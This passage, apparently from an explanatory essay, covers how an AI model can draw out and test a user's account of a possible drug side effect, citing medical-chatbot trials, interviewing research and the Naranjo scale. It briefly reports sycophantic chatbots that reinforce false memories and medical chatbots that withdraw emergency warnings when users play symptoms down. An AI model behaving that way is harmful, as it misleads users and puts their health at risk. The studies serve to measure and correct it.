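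Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, had six models consider what they would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced sycophancy to nearly zero without making the models less responsive to genuine evidence. Telling them not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. For the user with ringing ears, the model would imagine the same message from someone who thought the tablet was harmless. The ringing would still have begun two days after the first tablet, so the model would give that fact its full weight. The fact can lose weight when a program rewrites the message as a bare question.

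Even so, careful reasoning helps most when the model already has what it needs to find the answer. ChatGPT could have counted the letters in "seventeen" again, and Qwen3-4B could rework a science problem. But an assistant can't work out by reasoning whether the user's ears were already ringing before the first tablet, so it has to ask.

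## How an assistant can draw out and test a user's evidence

Users often leave out the details an assistant most needs because they can't tell which ones matter. Many ask about their health. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 percent of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

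### What users leave out

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomized trial of how well the public can use chatbots to make medical decisions. The researchers gave nearly 1,300 people online scenarios written by doctors, such as one in which a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends, and asked them what the condition might be and what to do next. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used other sources, mostly search engines.

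Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), the models identified the condition 95 percent of the time and the right action just over 56 percent of the time. Participants who used the same models identified the condition less than 35 percent of the time and the right action about 44 percent of the time. Those who used search engines identified the condition over 40 percent of the time.

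The models working alone had the whole scenario, while participants tended to pass it on in pieces. Two participants described the same emergency, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room, which could have killed a real patient. Nobody knows exactly why the answers differed, but a doctor would have asked the second participant how quickly the headache came on.

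Better questions would recover only part of the loss, because participants sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis and the models often mixed good advice with bad. The participants were also acting out illnesses they didn't have, so they could not notice anything new about their bodies when a chatbot asked. The researchers ran the trial in late 2024 with models that were then state of the art. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the old ones already scored 95 percent, which left little room for improvement in that area.

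### Assistants that ask

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, still asked nothing by default in 90 percent of its first replies to people's own health questions. A version the researchers had trained to seek context asked something in 96 percent.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that runs on Gemini 2.5 and takes a full medical history. AMIE chatted with 100 patients up to five days before their urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. It asks for the main complaint, then chooses further questions based on the diagnoses it is considering and the information it still lacks. It summarizes what it has understood and invites the patient to correct the summary before it lists possible diagnoses for the patient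 to discuss with their doctor.

AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 90 percent of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor. Its first choice was right for 56 percent. The chats also showed that two other patients wanted to discuss something different from the complaint on their charts. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one, though a supervisor corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

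The 90 percent figure can't be compared with the Oxford results, because AMIE could name seven conditions and the patients were describing their own illnesses. The study had no control group. Most of the doctors who answered a survey had read AMIE's list before the appointment, so the list may have influenced some of the diagnoses that later counted as correct. In 52 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis. AMIE's confidence rose by a similar amount during the conversation whether its final list was right or wrong, so an assistant can't treat rising confidence as a sign that it has asked enough.

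An assistant's choice of questions matters more than the number it asks. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing, instructed a model to ask about one thing at a time and to pick the question that best separates the diagnoses it is considering. For the user with ringing ears, "Did you ever notice ringing before your first tablet?" is a good question because a yes would count heavily against the tablet as the cause. "Is the ringing high or low?" is a poor one if drug-induced ringing sounds like any other kind, since either answer would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

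Developers can also train models to ask questions. *Note2Chat* (2026) turned doctors' notes into example interviews, used a second model to add missing questions and remove premature conclusions, and then fine-tuned a model on the result. It used simulated patients, which are easier to interview than real people because their symptoms are already recorded.

### Questions that change the answer

A badly worded question can distort a user's evidence. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, changing only the verb. Students asked about cars that "smashed" into each other estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average, and those asked about cars that "contacted" each other estimated 31.8. The actual speeds had much less influence. Four of the crashes happened at 20, 30, 40 and 40 miles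 per hour, and the average estimates for all four were between 36 and 40.

In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of another accident. A week later, Loftus and Palmer asked whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Of the 50 students whose earlier question about speed had used the word "smashed", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 whose question had used "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. Loftus and Palmer suggested that people merge what they saw with what a question implies, and can't tell the two apart afterward.

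A chatbot that agrees with the witness makes this worse. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of a robbery. Most of them then answered 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

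| How participants answered the misleading questions | False memories, out of five | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| They didn't (control group) | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| On a written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| With a scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| With a chatbot that praised and elaborated on their answers | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The difference between the survey and the scripted chatbot could be chance, so the main added harm came from the praise. The researchers had instructed the last chatbot to agree and reinforce, which exaggerates what an ordinary assistant would do. But developers produced something similar by accident with the flattering GPT-4o update.

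An assistant can easily ask a leading question without meaning to. "How soon after the tablet did the ringing start?" assumes that the tablet came first. It is safer to ask when the user first noticed the ringing and, separately, when they took the first tablet.

Police interviewers reduce the risk by letting the witness talk first. *The Segmented Interview* describes the standard British method, in which the interviewer asks for everything the witness remembers and listens without interrupting before asking follow-up questions. The follow-up is necessary because honest people leave out details they think are insignificant, much as the Oxford participants did. According to *The effect of response modality on witness statements*, the cognitive interview adds four techniques to help people remember. It asks witnesses to report everything, however trivial, picture the original surroundings,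 tell the events in a different order, and describe them from another perspective.

*The cognitive interview* (1999) combined 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees. Witnesses given a cognitive interview recalled many more correct details than those given an ordinary one (0.87 standard deviations) and slightly more incorrect ones (0.28). Accuracy was about the same, at 85 percent for the cognitive interview and 82 percent for the ordinary one. *The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) reviewed 25 years of research and also found a large increase in correct details and a small one in errors. Horry et al. (2020) describe the same pattern in a written version that witnesses complete alone, which is more like a chat with an assistant. They think people may relax their standard for what is worth reporting. An assistant that asks a user to report everything should therefore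 check the few details on which its answer depends, such as the date the ringing began.

A leading question can still affect people who have already given their own account. Loftus and Palmer's students had all described the accident in their own words before they read the verb in the question, and it still affected their answers. But the early account preserves what the witness remembered beforehand. In a chat it stays on the page, so the assistant can go back to it if a later answer conflicts. A new detail isn't suspicious in itself. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, found that witnesses commonly recalled new information in a second interview, with little loss of overall accuracy.

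A chatbot that asks neutral questions can even help people remember an event. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 people witnessed a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third of them gave a short account to a scripted chatbot, a third gave one to a person, and the rest, the control group, gave none. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled 56.7 correct items on average, the group that had spoken to a person recalled 52.5, and the control group recalled 38.2. The chatbot group made about as many errors as the control group. A user who notices something odd would do well to write it down the same day, even if nobody can explain it yet.

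### How drug safety staff grade a report

People who assess drug safety face the same problem as the assistant, since they receive reports from patients they can't examine. One of their standard tools is the Naranjo scale, which researchers at the University of Toronto published in 1981. Under the scoring rules given by LiverTox, a US National Institutes of Health reference site, each of ten questions earns points for yes or no, and "do not know" always scores 0. A total of 9 or more rates the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as probable, 1 to 4 as possible, and 0 or less as doubtful.

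The last two columns of the table give scores for the user with ringing ears. The first score is based only on the opening message. The second is for a hypothetical later point, when a doctor has examined the user thoroughly, found no other cause and agreed to a two-week break from the tablets, during which the ringing faded.

| Question | Yes | No | First message | After the break and examination |
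|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have conclusive reports already described this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient restarted the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
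| Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted this way to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence of the reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2 (possible) | 5 (probable) |

Without the examination, the later score would be 3, only "possible". An assistant can't add the two points for ruling out other causes itself, because the rules require a systematic and complete evaluation first. But it can find reasons to subtract a point by asking about loud noise, a recent cold or other medicines.

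The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden use six categories instead of points. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) lists them. Four grade the drug as a certain, probable, possible or unlikely cause of the reaction. "Conditional" is for reports that need more data, and "unassessable" is for reports with insufficient or contradictory information that nobody can supplement.

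The user's first message would count as "possible", because the timing is reasonable but something else could explain the ringing. After the break and the examination, the case would count as "probable", a category that doesn't require the patient to restart the drug. The case could hardly become "certain", because that category requires an objective, specific disorder or a recognized drug effect, and usually only the patient can hear the ringing.

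Neither scale is precise enough to replace a probability. The Naranjo scale gives the same two points for timing whether the ringing began two days or two months after the first dose, although the earlier estimate of 14 percent depended on that difference. A point for improvement after stopping also doesn't separate the effect of the drug from the effect of expecting harm, as the placebo months in SAMSON showed. People also score the same case differently. In one study that LiverTox cites, two reviewers used the Naranjo scale on 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed in only 45 percent of cases. Manjhi and colleagues conclude that no method of this kind is a gold standard.

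The questions are more useful to an assistant than the totals. Three of them can each change the score by three points: whether the reaction came after the drug, whether it returned when the user restarted the drug, and whether something else could explain it. A user can usually remember whether the reaction came after the drug, and can help identify other possible causes.

Restarting a drug is different because it means doing something to the patient. Some reactions are much worse the second time, and stopping certain drugs suddenly is dangerous too. A clinician should decide whether to stop or restart a drug, and an assistant should never propose either as a home experiment. It can safely ask what has already happened, because many people miss a few doses on a trip or run out over a weekend, and may remember whether the ringing changed.

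### Checks outside the conversation

Some evidence exists before the user contacts the assistant. A pharmacy receipt shows when the tablets arrived, and a text message to a friend about a strange noise shows that the user had noticed it by then. Both are better than memory because they date from before the user wondered about the cause. If no such records exist, the user can start rating the problem daily from 0 to 10. The ratings should include good days, since a diary of only bad days will make almost any suspected cause seem responsible.

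For the farmer's field, dated photographs from several years would help much more than another assurance. Someone can fake a photograph or give it the wrong date, so the assistant might compare the dates with river levels, which public agencies often publish. A neighbor's account helps if the neighbor describes the field before hearing what the farmer said. Asking "It floods every March, doesn't it?" would make the account much less useful because the question suggests the answer.

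An assistant can use web search to test the parts of a claim that other people have written about. For the tablet, it should look up the current leaflet and any published cases. Two detailed case reports would be enough for the extra point on Naranjo's first question.

The strongest check on a repeated effect is an N-of-1 trial like those in SAMSON. For a prescription drug, this needs a doctor and a pharmacy that can prepare identical placebos. For something harmless, a household can do a simple version. If a user says that the Wi-Fi router gives them a headache by morning, a housemate can toss a coin each evening, turn the router on for heads and off for tails, cover its lights and keep a hidden record of the results. The user keeps every device in airplane mode, and each morning rates the headache and guesses whether the router was on. Someone who is only guessing has about a 1% chance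 of getting at least nine out of ten nights right. If the headaches take days to fade, each on or off period has to last longer than a night.

A trial like this won't work for an effect that happens only once or can't be reversed. It also won't work when the user can't set the conditions at random, as with the farmer and rain.

### A conversation about ringing ears

Suppose the user writes, "This new tablet is making my ears ring, but the leaflet doesn't mention it." The assistant first asks whether they have lost any hearing or feel dizzy, because either could need urgent care. The user has neither symptom, so the assistant then writes, "Please tell me what happened, starting a few days before your first tablet. Include anything you noticed, even if it seems unimportant."

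The user replies that they took the first tablet on Monday evening and heard a steady ringing in bed on Wednesday. It has come back every night since. The assistant asks whether they had ever noticed ringing before Monday, and they say no. It asks what else was different that week, and they can't think of anything. The assistant reads the dates back, the user confirms them, and it searches for the current leaflet and for published cases. Then it answers:

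"I have no reason to doubt that your ears are ringing, or that you first noticed it two days after your first tablet. The leaflet doesn't list ringing, but it is based on trials of about 2,000 people, which would probably have missed an effect that happens to 1 person in 10,000. I found no published cases. The timing makes the tablet a more likely cause than it would seem from the leaflet alone. I'd roughly estimate the chance at one in seven, so something else is still more likely. It would help most to know whether a doctor or pharmacist can find another cause, and whether the ringing fades if they advise a break from the tablets. It's important to ask them before you stop or restart the tablets. If you have already missed a dose, what happened to the ringing?"

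The assistant could also explain how to report the ringing to the medicines regulator. If the user answers "I know it's the tablet," the assistant should not change its estimate of how likely the tablet is to be the cause, because the user has given no new evidence. If they remember hearing the ringing on Sunday, before they took the first tablet, the estimate should fall sharply.

### Unverified credentials and costly mistakes

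If the user had begun with "I'm a pharmacist," the assistant could have used more technical language and asked for the reasoning behind the claim. A real pharmacist can often name a mechanism or a published case, which the assistant can look up. It should then give weight to what it finds, and only a little to the claimed profession. A user who can't offer a reason may still be a pharmacist, but the assistant has nothing to check. Exam questions would prove little, since the user could get the answers from another chatbot.

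When a credential would give a user access to dangerous information, such as advice on lethal doses, the assistant should consider everyone who might send the same message and give only an answer it would be willing to give to all of them. It doesn't need a credential when users describe their own sensations.

The harm that an error would cause should affect what the assistant recommends, without changing its estimate of what is true. Let p be the probability that the user's claim is true, M the harm of failing to act if it is true, and F the harm of acting if it is false. Acting is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

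p > F / (F + M).

If missing a drug reaction would be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary call to a pharmacist, the assistant should suggest the call when the probability of a reaction is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. The estimate of 14 percent is well above that. If the tablet prevents strokes, and wrongly giving it up would be four times as bad as putting up with ringing that it causes, the threshold for stopping permanently is 80 percent. The 62 percent that the user reached after a successful break is below that threshold. If falsely accusing a neighbor in public of poisoning a dog would be 19 times as bad as staying silent when the neighbor did it, the threshold for making the accusation is 95 percent.

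These ratios are value judgments, and an assistant can't calculate them from medical data. The user should have a large say when the harm falls on them alone, and much less when it falls on the neighbor.

An assistant should also require more evidence to withdraw a warning than to give one. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports an evaluation of medical chatbots over more than 5,000 turns of conversation with simulated users. The chatbots at first correctly identified emergencies, such as bleeding during pregnancy, but tended to back down when the user played the symptoms down with phrases like "literally just a tiny amount". Such a firsthand report may well be accurate, but even light bleeding in pregnancy needs medical attention, so the assistant can believe the user and still repeat the warning. User ratings would be unlikely to reveal this fault, because a user who has just minimized a symptom will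 probably find a reassuring reply helpful.

### What the questions cost

Sayres and colleagues measured some of the drawbacks of asking questions. They had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both the ordinary Gemini model and the one trained to seek context. Conversations with the context-seeking model were longer, averaging 4.5 turns against 3.7, and 5.0 against 3.3 when the question was about the cause of a symptom. Participants who compared the two directly found the context-seeking model more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which they would choose next time.

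The researchers also showed the questioning model's answers and questions in separate columns, so the layout may partly explain the favorable results. They measured satisfaction but didn't check whether the answers were right. They cite earlier work in which simply telling models to ask clarifying questions made performance worse.

Users often ignore questions that are hard to find. In one of the smaller studies by Sayres and colleagues, the model placed its questions inside or after long answers, and only 1 of 10 participants answered any directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical. When an earlier version asked its questions before giving any answer, all 10 participants responded, and 8 preferred it to a version that answered immediately. *DiagLink* (2026), a system for taking medical histories, limits each turn to one or two questions to avoid tiring the patient. The physicians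 who supervised AMIE noticed that older patients often needed a long time, because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to describe.

Questions can also feel like an interrogation, especially if doctors have disbelieved the user before. Patients interviewed by Brodeur and colleagues often called AMIE empathetic and found it less intimidating than a clinic visit can be. But they had agreed to take part, and AMIE wasn't disputing what they said. An assistant can help by explaining why it is asking and by skipping questions whose answers wouldn't change its advice. For example, it needn't ask the exact hour the ringing began if the user only wants to know how to sleep through it.

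Some users will answer falsely, and a series of questions can teach them which answers support their claim. Someone who wants to blame the tablet will soon realize that the ringing should have started after the first dose. This is another reason to ask for the whole story before revealing which details matter. Asking this way won't stop a determined liar, who can also fake a diary or a photograph. When much depends on the account, the assistant should therefore state its conclusion conditionally, as in "if the ringing began on Wednesday".

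Much of this method comes from fields where people ask the questions, and researchers don't appear to have tested the whole method in a general-purpose assistant. Most of the interview experiments used crimes or accidents that witnesses had seen once, minutes or days earlier, whereas a user may be describing months of symptoms. Naranjo and colleagues designed their scale for clinical trials. The thresholds for action are untested too. A proper trial would recruit people with a new symptom, randomly assign them to an assistant that questions them this way or to an ordinary one, and find out months later which assistant had estimated the cause better.
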